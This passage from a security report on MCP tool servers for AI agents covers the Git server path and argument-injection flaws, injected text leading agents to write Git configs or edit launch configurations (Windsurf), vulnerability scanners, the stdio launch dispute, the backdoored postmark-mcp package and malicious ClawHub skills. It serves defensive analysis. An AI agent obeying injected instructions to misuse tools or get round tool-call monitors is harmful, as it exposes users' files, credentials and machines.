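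GitLab's *CVE-2026-27735* (2026) describes a fourth flaw, which the January release fixed. The `git_add` tool, which marks files for inclusion in the next recorded change, takes a list of file paths. The library function behind it did not check that relative paths stayed inside the repository. An agent could add a private file from elsewhere on the machine, and a later upload of the repository could publish it. The December fix checked the repository's location but not the list of files, which is a separate argument. Version 2026.1.14 is the earliest without any of the four flaws.

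### Why a file-writing tool made the Git server more dangerous

With the Git server alone, Cyata could read, overwrite and remove files, but it found no way to run a program of the attacker's choosing. It found one when the agent could also write files, either through a tool such as Anthropic's Filesystem server or through an AI code editor with the ability built in, such as Cursor. Cyata says that most setups at the time had at least one of these, though some editors have since tightened their restrictions.

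A Git repository's settings are in an ordinary text file and, by design, can name a command for Git to run during routine operations. The Git server had no tool for writing such settings, while the file-writing tool could write them but could not run anything. If an agent had both, injected text could lead it to put a command in a new repository's settings and then trigger the command with a routine Git operation.

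A review of each tool on its own would probably miss this, because "write a text file" and "add a file to the repository" both sound harmless, and both tools worked as described. In the notation used earlier, the actual effects E(*t*, *x*, *s*) of a Git call depend on the state of the machine, *s*, which the file-writing tool changes. A Git call that was safe earlier can therefore run an attacker's program when it is repeated with the same arguments.

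Removing `git_init` took away the easiest way to get a repository into a folder that the file tool could write to. The removal would presumably not help if the file tool could already change an existing repository's settings. Cyata advises administrators to check which servers run together and to watch for `.git` folders where no repository should be. Barring the file tool from `.git` folders would also make sense.

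### Whether a stricter policy would have helped

A stricter policy would have helped most with `git_init`. The website's repository already existed, so the agent didn't need to create one, and a policy that allowed only the tools required for the job would have excluded `git_init`. The administrator could have written that policy without knowing about the flaw.

The administrator could also have enforced the repository limit with an argument rule that allowed Git calls only when `repo_path` was exactly `/work/website`. The monitor would then have blocked any call that named the contracts. But the server already had an option for this purpose, and an administrator who trusted it would have had little reason to repeat the limit in the policy. To learn that the rule was necessary, the administrator would have had to read the server's code or try a path outside the limit. Either would have exposed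 the flaw, which the maintainers could then have fixed for everyone.

A cautious administrator might routinely repeat every limit in the policy, which would have helped here. However, someone must then write and maintain a rule for every argument that can hold a path, and it is easy to overlook one, such as the list of files in `git_add`. A monitor on a different machine from the server also receives only the text of a path and cannot follow symbolic links on the server's disk, so an exact match is safer than a rule about how the path begins.

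The argument injection would have been the hardest to anticipate. A rule could have required `target` to begin with a letter or a digit, but whoever wrote it would have needed to consider how the server builds its Git command, which the tool's description does not explain. The server's own fix also uses Git to check that the named version exists, which a monitor without access to the repository cannot do.

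Systems such as ToolFence, which tie a tool's arguments to the user's request, might have blocked the attack without Git-specific rules, because the harmful value would have come from the poisoned text. However, agents often learn a version's name only while they work, for instance by reading the project's history. A rule that blocked every value the user did not supply would also block much of this ordinary work.

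### Tracing input to dangerous operations

In each of the Git flaws, text from a tool call reached a sensitive operation without an adequate check. Programmers can search for this pattern automatically with taint analysis, which follows outside input from the point where it enters a program, called a source, through assignments and function calls. It raises an alert if the input reaches a dangerous operation, called a sink, without passing an adequate check. Sinks include opening a file, running a command and contacting a web address. In `git_diff`, the source was the `target` argument and the sink was the call to Git, with no check in between.

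General-purpose analysers do badly on tool servers. *Unsafe by Flow* (Hou, Zhao and Wang, 2026) tested five analysers on 32 confirmed vulnerabilities in MCP servers. CodeQL, a widely used analyser from GitHub, detected one, Semgrep detected eight and Snyk Code detected ten. MCPScan, which has rules written for MCP, detected eleven. The paper's own analyser, MCP-BiFlow, detected 30. It detected all four flaws in the Git server, which were among the 32, while CodeQL and Semgrep detected none of the four.

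The main difficulty is finding the sources. Developers register tools in many different ways, and an analyser cannot start tracing from a tool if it does not recognise how that tool was registered. MCP-BiFlow first identifies the function that handles each tool, then follows data in two directions, from the call's arguments to sensitive operations and from outside content to the tool's output.

Hou and colleagues also describe a server that looks up published security reports. It fetched a report from a website and then executed part of the response as code. The call's arguments would look ordinary, because the dangerous text arrives from the website after the monitor has approved the call.

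Taint analysis can raise false alarms, because the program may contain a check that the analyser failed to recognise, or the flagged value may be constant. *VIPER-MCP* (Sun, Kang and colleagues, 2026) therefore adds a second stage that runs the tool and tests whether an agent can trigger the flaw.

VIPER-MCP begins with CodeQL, to which Sun and colleagues added their own rules for MCP. It looks for three kinds of flaw:

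- In command injection, text from the call becomes part of a system command.
- In path traversal, a file path leads outside the folder where it should stay.
- In server-side request forgery, the caller gets the server to contact an address that the caller could not or should not reach.

A plain alert gives only a location in a file, so VIPER-MCP analyzes the code again to find the function that contains the flaw and the tool that leads to it. Without this step, the second stage would often test the wrong tool.

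In the second stage, VIPER-MCP runs the server in an isolated environment and attaches monitoring code to the dangerous functions. A language model writes requests in ordinary language that might lead an agent to call the suspect tool with a harmful value. An agent receives each request and chooses its own tool calls, while the monitoring code records whether the value reaches the dangerous function.

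If the agent picks the wrong tool, VIPER-MCP rewrites the request. If the right tool receives a value that has no effect, VIPER-MCP changes the value. In their large scan, Sun and colleagues counted a flaw only if the harmful operation ran and had a visible effect.

The agents often corrected odd-looking values or replaced them with harmless ones before calling the tool, so even an obvious flaw in the code could be hard to trigger. In one case that Sun and colleagues describe, the agent altered the value for several rounds before passing it on unchanged, and VIPER-MCP needed eight rounds in all to produce a visible effect. This behavior gives some protection, but a persistent attacker can overcome it.

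### What VIPER-MCP found

Sun and colleagues ran VIPER-MCP on 39,884 open-source repositories containing MCP servers, all written in Python, JavaScript or TypeScript. They confirmed 106 previously unknown flaws, 67 of which had received CVE numbers by the time they wrote the paper.

One was in Bytebot, a popular agent that operates a computer. Its tool for writing files inserted the file path into a system command that ran with administrator rights, so a caller who controlled the path could run any command inside the software's container. The tool's description mentioned only writing a file. A policy that allowed the agent to write files would have exposed everything in that container.

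Sun and colleagues also compared VIPER-MCP with two existing scanners. MCPSafetyScanner uses a team of language models to probe a running server, and Cisco's MCP Scanner mainly examines tool descriptions and other information about the server. The test used 130 servers with known flaws and 130 in which two security experts had found no flaws of the relevant kinds.

| Scanner | Sound servers wrongly flagged | Flawed servers missed |
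|---|---|---|
| VIPER-MCP | 0 of 130 | 10 of 130 (7.7%) |
| MCPSafetyScanner | 56 of 130 (43.1%) | 83 of 130 (63.8%) |
| Cisco's MCP Scanner | 32 of 130 (24.6%) | 95 of 130 (73.1%) |

Cisco's scanner missed so many because the flaws were in the code and did not show in the descriptions. Both of the older scanners also tended to flag tools that were powerful but not flawed.

The 7.7% miss rate makes VIPER-MCP look better than it is, since 67 of the 130 flawed servers were in the test only because VIPER-MCP had found their flaws. Sun and colleagues attribute all ten misses to kinds of flaw that VIPER-MCP does not look for, such as SQL injection, in which a caller's text alters a database query. The misses must therefore come from the other 63 servers, which gives a miss rate of about 16% on flaws that other people had discovered. VIPER-MCP raised no false alarms among 130 servers, which is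 a good result but is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 2%.

VIPER-MCP's results also depend on which language model writes and scores the requests. With GPT-5.4-mini, it triggered flaws in 83 to 88 of the 130 servers, depending on which model acted as the agent. With Claude Haiku 4.5, it triggered flaws in at most two, because that model usually refused to write requests that probe for vulnerabilities.

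### Servers on the public internet

VIPER-MCP analyzes source code, but a live server may run an older version or have protections that its repository does not show. In *Exposed by Design*, Padilla (2026) examined live servers in July 2026. Padilla confirmed 640 servers through an automated search of eleven sources, including package registries and internet-wide scans, and tested 414 of them by sending requests and examining the responses. After checking the results by hand, Padilla filed 68 vulnerabilities as security advisories.

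In one case, a tool for searching documents put the search text directly into a database query, so a caller could change the query. In another, a tool that fetched web pages would also contact the internal address from which cloud machines obtain their credentials. Padilla inferred this because the request took 11.9 seconds instead of the usual 0.3, but he did not retrieve any credentials. The developer fixed the flaw by restricting the tool to a list of approved sites.

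Padilla also found that 380 of the 414 servers, or 91.8%, lacked OAuth, a standard way of granting a program limited access through tokens. Padilla sometimes treats these servers as having no authentication, but a server without OAuth may still require an API key or a fixed password. In the scan of 21 July, 106 of 464 confirmed servers, about 23%, offered tools without requiring a credential. The share of all live servers without OAuth is probably lower than 91.8%, because Padilla tested only servers that could be reached without logging in and excluded those that rejected the first probes.

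Even the lower figure is troubling for anyone who relies on a permission policy, because an attacker can bypass the agent's monitor and call an open server's tools directly. Across the 640 servers, Padilla counted 687 tools that appeared to run system commands and required no credentials. These tools may contain no coding mistakes, and VIPER-MCP would not count them as flawed, because they are meant to run commands.

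Padilla worked alone, and the testing software relies on indirect signs such as delays and response size. Its individual tests flagged many more servers than the 68 advisories suggest, including 38 for command injection. Padilla treats those counts as estimates. The study also excluded servers that run on a user's own machine, as Anthropic's Git server commonly does.

### Known vulnerabilities and their repair

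Two 2026 datasets describe flaws that people have already reported. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (Shi, Fu and colleagues, 2026) covers 53 vulnerabilities in 45 servers, including 27 command injections and nine path traversals. In 43 of them (81%), input reached a dangerous operation unchecked, which is the pattern that taint analysis looks for. Forty of the 53 took effect when an agent called a tool, and the other 13 when a client connected to the server and registered its tools.

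The dataset from He and colleagues is smaller, with 24 vulnerabilities, and covers client programs and development kits as well as servers. They trace 18 of the 24 to insufficient input checking, which agrees with Shi and colleagues' result. They also rate 21 (87.5%) as critical or high severity, but this figure is less reliable.

They rate all three flaws Cyata found as critical. But The Hacker News reports scores of 7.1 to 8.8 out of 10 on one version of the standard severity scale, which count as high, and 6.3 to 6.5 on a newer version, which count as medium. Because the dataset is so small, using the newer scores for those three flaws alone would reduce the share from 87.5% to 75%.

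Sun and colleagues describe three common repairs for these flaws. A programmer can pass arguments separately instead of assembling a command as text, accept only values from an approved list, or resolve a path and check that it stays inside the permitted folder. They consider separate arguments the strongest because the shell no longer interprets the input, whereas a list must be complete and a path check must come after every change to the path. The flaw in `git_diff` is an exception to their ranking, because when the called program has its own options, the programmer must also check what each separate argument contains.

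Repairs are often larger than these descriptions suggest. Shi and colleagues found that published repairs changed an average of 204 lines of code in three or four files, though a few big rewrites could account for much of that. Of 41 repairs, 19 replaced the unsafe code with a safer implementation and 17 added checks on the input. Three removed the feature, as Anthropic's maintainers did with `git_init`, and two moved the tool into an isolated environment.

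Four of the 41 repaired flaws (9.8%) remained exploitable. In one example from Shi and colleagues, the developer of a server that converts web pages to text added a filter to stop the tool from fetching private addresses, but a user later pointed out that the filter could be bypassed. Installing the latest version is necessary but may not remove a flaw.

Developers took an average of 37.3 days to fix the flaws they did fix, and those still open when the study ended had been public for an average of 92.3 days. The 37.3 days can't be compared with the 177 days for the Git server, because Shi and colleagues start counting when a flaw becomes public, while Cyata reported its findings privately. By the study's measure, Anthropic's response would look almost immediate, because the advisories and the last fixes appeared within about a day of each other.

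Since repairs are slow, Shi and colleagues propose SpellSmith, a stopgap that adds security warnings to a tool's description and asks the model to reconsider each call before making it. With GPT-4o, it cut the success rate of 792 malicious prompts from 63.9% to 0.13%, or one prompt. It could be useful for a server whose code nobody can change.

The warnings leave the flaw in the tool, so a caller who bypasses the model can still exploit it. All the test prompts were malicious, so the test did not measure how many legitimate calls the warnings would block. Even warnings about the wrong kind of flaw reduced successful attacks to 12.8% without the reconsideration step, so part of the effect may come from the model being more cautious in general.

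### Why these figures do not give a simple rate

The fraction of tool servers with a dangerous flaw is unclear, because published figures range from under 1% to 86%. The highest comes from *MCP-in-SoS* (Kumar, Srikanteswara and colleagues, 2026), which scanned the code of 222 Python servers and found at least one recognised type of weakness in 191 of them. The table compares this with the other scans.

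| Study | Sample | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues | 222 Python repositories | Repositories with at least one weakness reported by code scanners | 191 (86.0%) |
| Hou and colleagues | 15,452 repositories | Unsafe data paths confirmed by manual review | 118, in 87 servers |
| Sun and colleagues | 39,884 repositories | New flaws confirmed by running the tool | 106 |
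| Padilla | 414 live servers | Flaws found by probing and checked by hand | 68 |

Much of the difference comes from how much proof each study required. A scanner can flag a weakness that an attacker cannot use. Hou and colleagues started with 549 groups of suspicious data paths and confirmed 118 vulnerabilities after review. In many of the groups they rejected, the caller did not control the address the server contacted. If attackers also cannot use most of the weaknesses found in Kumar and colleagues' scan, the share of exploitable servers is far below 86%.

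The samples also differ. A public code repository may be a hobby project that nobody runs, whereas Padilla's servers were all in operation, although 193 of the 464 that Padilla confirmed on 21 July had disappeared three days later. The 68 vulnerabilities may be spread across fewer than 68 of the 414 servers, because a single server can have several. The datasets of known vulnerabilities cannot be used to calculate a rate, because they include only servers in which someone found a flaw.

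The 106 flaws in 39,884 repositories amount to about one for every 376. This is a lower bound on how common flaws are, because VIPER-MCP looks for only three kinds of flaw in three programming languages and does not cover mistakes in login procedures or in a program's logic. It can also confirm a flaw only if the server starts in a test environment, and some servers cannot start without outside services.

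A survey of known vulnerabilities in May 2025 would have found none in the Git server, which had been available since November 2024. OSV now lists every version before the December fix as affected by the unchecked repository limit.

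## Commands that run when a tool server starts

The flaws in Anthropic's Git server take effect when an agent calls a tool. Before that, a program has to start the server, which on a user's own machine means running a command. In April 2026, the security company OX Security reported in *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* that many products let outsiders choose that command, and it blamed the design of MCP. Anthropic replied that the design was working as intended.

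### How a local server starts

An agent application can connect to a tool server over a network or run the server as a local program. For local servers, MCP uses stdio, named after standard input and output, the text streams that an operating system gives each program. In the current specification (Model Context Protocol, *stdio*, 2026), the client launches the server as a subprocess (a program started by another program), writes requests to its input and reads replies from its output. The first specification (Model Context Protocol, 2024) had the same arrangement and recommended that clients support it whenever possible. The Agentic AI Foundation explains that MCP's designers originally had in mind a single application, such as Claude Desktop, talking to a server on the same machine.

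The client reads the command for launching a server from a configuration, often a small text file. In the designer's office, the entry for the image converter might be the command `python` with the argument `convert_server.py`. When the designer opens the agent application, it reads this entry and has the operating system run Python with that file. The new process normally gets the same access to files and the network as the designer. The client can then request the server's list of tools, and the model can later propose a call to `convert_image`.

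A monitor for tool calls acts only at the end of this sequence. If someone had replaced the entry with a command that deletes the designer's documents, the command would have deleted them before the client requested a list of tools. A policy that denied every tool call would not have prevented the deletion, and a log of tool calls would not record it.

The specification sets no limit on which command a configuration may name. It also recommends that clients restart a server that exits unexpectedly, so a client might run a harmful command more than once.

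### What OX Security found

Researchers at OX Security started with GPT Researcher, an open-source research agent that let users add their own tool servers. According to ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain*, they found that any command a user entered when adding a server ran on the machine hosting the software. A command that failed to start a working server still ran before the user got an error message. The researchers first suspected an adapter from LangChain, which makes software for building agents, then traced the behaviour to the official MCP software kits. OX Security names the Python, TypeScript, Java and Rust kits among those affected.

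The late error message is less serious than it sounds, because a client cannot tell whether a program is a tool server until the program is running and has answered a request. Any client that launches local servers will therefore sometimes run a program that turns out not to be one. It matters more who supplied the command. OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* also makes this distinction. It treats an application that always launches the same Python file as using the kit as intended, and one that passes on a command typed by a user as following bad practice.

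OX Security found four ways an outsider could get control of the command. The examples come from its *MCP Supply Chain Advisory* and its summary of the findings.

| How an outsider could set the command | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| A settings page accepts any command | LiteLLM, for users who have logged in | Fixed in version 1.83.7 |
| A filter permits only certain programs, but their options can run others | Upsonic | Warning added from version 0.72.0 |
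| Injected text leads an agent to edit the configuration file | Windsurf, an AI code editor | No fix listed |
| The settings page offers only remote servers, but the software behind it still accepts local ones | DocsGPT | Patched |

Windsurf's agent could write to the file that lists its tool servers. Instructions hidden in web content could make the agent add an entry, and the editor then ran the new command without asking the user. LangFlow, a tool for building agents, belongs in the table's first row and did not require a login. OX Security found 915 copies of it on the public internet, although its developers had designed it for local use. OX reported the problem on 11 January 2026, and the maintainers first acknowledged it directly on 18 March.

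The researchers ran commands on six live services with real customers. They made more than 30 disclosures to vendors and maintainers, and the OX Security advisory lists 12 CVE numbers for their findings. It also lists five that others reported separately in 2025 and 2026, including one in MCP Inspector, the testing program whose flaw Microsoft also cited.

OX's much larger figures, more than 150 million downloads and up to 200,000 vulnerable instances, are estimates of exposure, not counts of compromised systems. flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, a blog post by the developer of a competing agent gateway, gives 73 million downloads for the official Python kit, 57 million for LiteLLM and 22 million for FastMCP, another MCP library. These add up to 152 million, which is presumably where OX's download figure comes from.

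The download total counts many installations more than once, because installing a package that depends on the kit usually downloads the kit too. Many of the downloads must also be for applications that launch only commands their developers chose. The 200,000 figure is also an extrapolation. According to flyingpenguin, OX identified 7,374 vulnerable servers through Shodan, a search engine for machines connected to the internet.

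OX also wrote that anyone who builds on the kits is exposed too. Smimite, whose team audited its own MCP server after reading the advisory, considers the finding narrower than the headline implies, because it concerns clients that accept launch settings from untrusted sources. OX's examples fit this reading better than the broader claim.

### The dispute over responsibility

Anthropic told OX that the behaviour was expected. In a statement that ITPro reprints, the company said it did not consider this a valid vulnerability because it "requires explicit user permission for the file change". According to OX, as reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *Systemic Flaw in MCP Protocol Could Expose 150 Million Downloads*, Anthropic also called the design a secure default and said developers were responsible for checking input. LangChain likewise told OX that application authors must validate untrusted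 input. FastMCP's maintainers pointed out that the specification calls for a subprocess.

OX answered that developers are not security engineers and that tens of thousands of them cannot each be expected to discover the same danger. It wanted the official kits changed, which it said would instantly protect every project that uses them.

Anthropic is right that a client cannot launch a local program without running a command. The security company ARMO points out that older software does the same. Jupyter, a notebook program popular with data scientists, has started its computing processes from commands in configuration files since about 2015, and ARMO says nobody calls this a critical vulnerability. Some code editors also run a command from a project's development-container settings as soon as someone opens the folder. These comparisons are fair when only the machine's owner can change the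 configuration file, but they are much less reassuring when a stranger can fill in the same fields on a website.

The argument that the user gave permission has a similar limit. Anthropic's statement refers to a change to a file, so it seems to describe a coding assistant that asks its user before editing the configuration. On a hosted service, the person who enters and approves the command may be an attacker running it on someone else's machine.

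OX Security found that Claude Code, Cursor and several similar coding assistants required at least one user action before the configuration changed, but that a user could take that action without knowing what the new entry would do. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* warns that people who must constantly click "approve" may stop paying close attention. A prompt still helps, and Windsurf was the only code editor in which OX's attack needed no user action.

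OX Security argues for a safer default because developers made the same mistake so often. A developer who passes a visitor's text to the kit gets no warning, and the program works normally in testing. OX suggested that developers write a list of commands for users to choose from, or that the kit require a setting called `allow_unsafe_command_execution` before running arbitrary commands. The kit receives only the command's text, which doesn't show whether a developer or a visitor wrote it. But requiring the setting would make developers decide whether to allow arbitrary commands, which would probably have prevented some of the flaws in the advisory.

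The change would not work "instantly", though, because developers would first have to install the new version of the kit, and some existing applications would stop working until someone changed them. Products such as LangFlow, which let users add whatever server they like, might switch the setting on. The maintainers also have a reason to resist. According to the bdtechtalks article *The 'by design' security flaw of Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, they want flexibility, with a universal standard that does not dictate what developers can run.

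The developers of Flowise, another tool for building agents, did check the input, as Anthropic says developers should. They permitted only certain programs and removed special characters, but one of the permitted programs had an option for running any other command, which let OX Security get past the filter in a single step. The mistake resembles the one in `git_diff`, where Git treated a piece of text as an option.

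flyingpenguin takes this as proof that leaving the problem to developers does not work. But it counts equally against one of OX's own proposals, that the kits block high-risk programs by default. Many local servers need a general-purpose program such as Python to run at all, and anyone who can choose Python's arguments can make it do almost anything. A list of permitted commands is safe only if it fixes the arguments too.

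llmist's *MCP Security*, the documentation of a smaller agent library, shows that an explicit setting is practical. The library refuses to launch a program that is not on its list unless the developer marks that server as trusted. Its documentation calls the list necessary but not sufficient, partly because it does nothing to confine the process once it starts.

OX therefore seems right that the official kits should ask for an explicit choice, even if it exaggerates by calling the launch mechanism itself a vulnerability. Application developers would still have to check who can access their applications' settings. SecurityWeek, though otherwise sympathetic to OX, also says it is fair to hold developers responsible for the security of what they build.

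### What has changed since April

By the time OX published its findings in April, Anthropic had updated its security guidance to advise caution with stdio adapters, but flyingpenguin points out that the code did not change. Tom's Hardware notes that the Linux Foundation governs MCP while Anthropic maintains the reference kits, so a new default in those kits would still have been largely up to Anthropic.

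The specification of 28 July 2026 was the largest revision since MCP's launch, and all four main kits supported it by the end of the first day, according to Kale (2026) in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*. None of the revisions in Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) restricts launch commands. One removes the opening exchange in which client and server identified themselves, but this doesn't change the risk at launch because the command always ran before that exchange.

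Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* states the maintainers' position more fully than Anthropic's short replies did. A malicious local server "already has arbitrary code execution by virtue of being run", and the kits do not try to protect the client from it. The stdio transport "is not a sandbox", and anyone who wants to run a server with reduced privileges must enforce the separation themselves. Injection bugs in the kits' own code still count as vulnerabilities. The project's security group lists stdio process isolation as a topic for the transports working group, so the maintainers may do more.

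OX Security marks LiteLLM, DocsGPT and Bisheng as patched, and Letta fixed its official service. OX lists no fix for GPT Researcher, Agent Zero, Fay, Jaaz or Langchain-Chatchat, though their developers may have released one since. The advisory gives the affected versions of Flowise as ">3.1.0", which may be a misprint for versions before 3.1.0, so Flowise users may need to confirm the affected versions with the developers.

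### Controls that apply at launch

The most direct control is a fixed list of servers. An administrator writes out each complete command, including its arguments, and users pick a server by name. A listing in a public directory is a poor reason to include a server, since nine of the eleven directories that OX tested accepted its malicious sample. A fixed command can still run different code if it downloads the latest version of a package each time it starts.

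If a hosted service does not need local servers, its developers should reject them in the code that receives the request. Letta and DocsGPT had only left the option off the settings page, so an attacker could restore it by altering the request.

Anyone who can edit the file that holds the list can change the list. Cantina, a security company, puts the trust boundary at the launch fields, because if a model, a user's input or a writable configuration file can influence them, untrusted input can start programs on the machine. The office could store the file under an administrator's account and give the agent's account read-only access.

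A permission policy can help when an agent edits the configuration through an ordinary file-writing tool. The monitor can deny that call, although it never receives the launch command itself. A rule against such edits must also cover every other way of changing the file, such as a shell command, and it cannot block changes made through a settings page that the agent does not use. Where a person must approve a new server, the prompt should show the whole command. OX Security's *The MCP Supply Chain Risk* recommends choosing code editors that warn about configuration changes, as GitHub Copilot did in the company's tests.

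Isolating the server in a sandbox limits the damage if a bad command gets through. The application has to set up the sandbox before starting the server inside it, because a server that sandboxes itself runs with full access until it does so. User approval does not replace isolation. According to the Claude Code documentation, a shell command that the user approves can still write anywhere the user's account can, and Anthropic offers sandboxing as a separate setting.

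Some vendors rejected OX Security's reports, saying their products already ran such commands in a sandbox. OX accepts that a sandbox can keep an attacker away from other users' data, but points out that the attacker could still mine cryptocurrency or route traffic through the machine. A sandbox that runs strangers' commands must therefore also limit processing time and outgoing connections.

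## An email tool that copied every message to its author

The flawed servers described so far were dangerous because an outsider could misuse them. In September 2025 the security company Koi reported an MCP server whose own publisher had added code to steal from its users. Koi called it the first malicious MCP server seen in real use.

Companies use Postmark to send emails such as invoices and password resets. Postmark had written an MCP server and put the code on GitHub, but according to the company, it had not published the server on npm, the main registry of JavaScript packages. A developer with the username phanpak copied the code to npm under the same name, `postmark-mcp`. The copy's author field named Jabal Torres, who works at Postmark and created the real server.

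Up to version 1.0.15, the copy worked the same way as Postmark's server. Version 1.0.16 added one line that put an outside address in the blind-copy (BCC) field of outgoing emails, where the other recipients could not see it.

Snyk's *Malicious MCP Server on npm postmark-mcp Harvests Emails* prints the code of version 1.0.18, in which only the `sendEmail` tool adds the address that receives the copies. A second tool, which sends emails based on stored templates, does not add it. A company that sent its password resets from templates may therefore have lost less than most reports suggest, since they say that the server copied every email.

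### A two-day history

Accounts differ on how long the package was legitimate. BeyondMachines writes that the developer maintained a legitimate server for 15 versions over several months, while Techzine's *Malware in MCP server reveals fundamental security problem* says the backdoor forwarded emails for months. Both accounts probably trace back to the post in which Koi warned, in general terms, that a tool can be legitimate for months before it becomes malicious.

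Snyk gives a much shorter timeline, in which the package first appeared on 15 September 2025 and version 1.0.18 was out by 17 September. The Hacker News (2025) gives the same upload date, and The Stack's *Postmark MCP dupe was quietly sending emails to a third-party* also dates the harmful update to 17 September. The download count fits this shorter timeline too. The Hacker News reports 1,643 downloads in total, which a package with 1,500 downloads a week would have passed early in its second week.

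So the package had no backdoor for about two days. The backdoored version was available for about eight more days, until Koi published its findings on 25 September and the package disappeared from npm. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025) lists the package as malicious from version 1.0.16.

A rule against installing anything less than a month old would have been enough to block this package. Its fifteen versions may have made it look mature, but the publisher produced them in two days. Testing a tool for weeks can still fail to protect an office if the publisher waits months before adding harmful code.

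The number of victims is much less certain than the dates. Koi's measured figure is about 1,500 downloads a week. By what it calls a guess, Koi assumed that 20% were in active use, which gave 300 organisations, and that each sent 10 to 50 emails a day, which gave 3,000 to 15,000 stolen emails daily. One organisation can download a package many times, automated programs that copy or scan the registry also add to the count, and some of the downloads were of the harmless versions. Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious AI Agent Server Reportedly Steals Emails* gives a different figure of 15,000 users, where Koi had 1,500 downloads.

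### One approved email

Suppose the designer asks an agent to email an invoice to a client. The office's policy allows `sendEmail` only for addresses on its client list. The agent chooses the right tool and fills in the client's address, a subject and the text. Nobody has planted any instructions. The monitor finds the address on the list and allows the call.

The server now builds the message, adds the second recipient and passes it to Postmark, using the office's access token. Postmark delivers the invoice to both addresses. The server returns a success message to the agent with the message's ID, the client's address and the subject.

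In the earlier notation, D contains one delivery and E contains two. Two days before, with version 1.0.15 installed, the same call would have had only the declared effect.

Argument rules and human approval would both have missed the copy. The `sendEmail` tool has no BCC argument, so a rule against unknown BCC addresses would have had nothing to check. The model never received the stranger's address, so it couldn't have questioned sending the copy, which Koi faults the assistant for not doing. A person asked to approve the call would have seen the same harmless arguments.

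**The audit log** would have recorded one permitted call to `sendEmail` and a report of success. The server's own log gave only the stated recipient and the subject. The office could still have used its audit log afterwards to find out which emails had gone through the tool and therefore which passwords to change.

**Checking that a tool's description is unchanged** is a sensible defence against a server that rewrites its descriptions to mislead the model, but it would not have detected this change. Snyk found no notable difference between versions 1.0.15 and 1.0.18 apart from the code that builds the email, so the tool's name, description and list of arguments stayed the same. Comparing fingerprints of the code would have revealed the change.

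Network rules would probably have failed as well. Even if an administrator had confined the server to a sandbox and let it contact only Postmark, the copy would have left the office in the same request as the real email, and Postmark's servers would then have sent it on. Snyk advises victims to block outgoing traffic to the outside address's domain. This is a harmless precaution, but it would not have stopped these copies, because the office's machine never contacted that domain.

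Reducing the tool's privileges would not have helped either, because an email tool must be able to send email and the theft required nothing more. A limit on recipients would have had to apply after the tool built the message, either at Postmark or in a relay the office controlled.

Code review could have caught the line, which was in plain text with a fixed address. Anyone who compared version 1.0.16 with the previous version would have found few other changes. But a review on 16 September would have approved code that did not yet contain the line. That approval would have protected the office only if the office then refused to install any later version without another review.

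The type of review matters too. Taint analysis would have had no outside input to trace, because the publisher had written the address into the program. A trial run of the kind ToolGuardian performs, against an imitation of Postmark, would have had a better chance of catching the backdoor if someone had compared the recipients in the outgoing message with those in the call. Koi, which sells software that monitors packages for changes in behaviour, says its product caught the backdoor as soon as it appeared, but Koi published the finding eight days after the release.

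Postmark's own record was the best evidence, because the tool's publisher did not control it. Postmark, Koi and Snyk all tell users to search their email logs, and Koi and Snyk say to look for copies sent to the outside domain. An office could also automate this check with a separate program that has read access to the Postmark account, looks up each message and compares its recipients with those in the approved call. This could have prevented the second email from being copied, though not the first.

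Koi contacted the developer, who did not reply but removed the package from npm. Copies already installed kept working and adding the extra address, so the theft continued until users uninstalled them.

### How malicious tools enter circulation

Semgrep's *So the first malicious MCP server has been found on npm* (2025) explains that publishing on npm takes only an account and one command. Postmark had not used its server's name on npm, so phanpak could take it. Koi describes the incident both as a reputable developer turning on his users and as a classic impersonation. The second fits better, given the copied name and the two-day history. The developer's motive is unknown.

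Directories of tool servers could catch impostors, but many do not review submissions. According to OX Security's summary for managers, nine of eleven directories accepted the company's malicious test server without reviewing it, and only GitHub's managed registry blocked it. The summary does not explain what happened at the remaining directory. About six months earlier, *Toward Understanding Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (2025) had traced a range of weaknesses, including ways for attackers to hijack servers, to the lack of a vetted submission process.

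Attackers exploited this kind of openness on a large scale in early 2026 through ClawHub, the official site where OpenClaw users share add-ons. These add-ons, called skills, combine written instructions for the agent with optional program files. According to *ClawHavoc*, a report by the Chinese security company Antiy, anyone with a GitHub account at least a week old could publish a skill. The report dates the first malicious skill to 27 January. On 31 January alone, seven attackers uploaded 386 malicious skills.

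Koi (2026) then audited every skill on the site and named the main campaign ClawHavoc. VirusTotal (2026), a service that checks files for malware, separately examined the busiest attacker's output, so its counts measure something different from Koi's.

| Source | What it counted | Malicious |
|---|---|---|
| Koi, first audit | All 2,857 skills then on ClawHub | 341, of which 335 from one campaign |
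| Antiy, 5 February | Packages in ClawHub's historical repository | 1,184, from 12 accounts |
| VirusTotal, February | Skills analysed from one account | 314 |
| Koi, update of 16 February | Directory of more than 10,700 skills | 824 |

About 12% of the skills in Koi's first audit were malicious. Antiy's total is higher than Koi's later total, probably because Antiy's includes packages that ClawHub had already removed. Antiy attributes 677 packages to the account that VirusTotal examined and 390 to another, so these two accounts supplied 90% of its total.

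These are counts of uploads, and the harm those uploads caused is harder to establish. Tencent's *We Scanned 50,000 Skills* (2026) reports 247,693 installations and $2.3 million in stolen cryptocurrency, but cites no source for either figure.

The documentation for most of the skills in Koi's audit told the user to install a helper program first. The helper was malware that stole passwords and cryptocurrency wallets. On Windows it came in a password-protected archive, which antivirus software could not open. The attack did not need the agent to do anything wrong, and a monitor for tool calls would not detect it because the user ran the program.

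A few skills were closer to `postmark-mcp`. Two offered a working search of a betting site, but a line among the ordinary code gave an attacker control of the machine whenever someone searched. Another provided weather reports but also sent the file holding the agent's service keys to an outside website. Egress control could have blocked that transfer, because the skill contacted the website directly instead of going through a service it was allowed to use.

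Permission policies do help against skills whose written instructions are harmful. Unit 42, a security research group, warns that such skills can use accounts the agent is already logged in to. The monitor can deny the resulting tool calls, as it can with prompt injection.

### What directory review has changed

ClawHub first removed the known malicious skills by hand and let users report others. According to Antiy, the site now hides a skill automatically once three different users have reported it. This depends on victims noticing the problem, but people who received an email, for example, could not have seen that it was also blind-copied to someone else.

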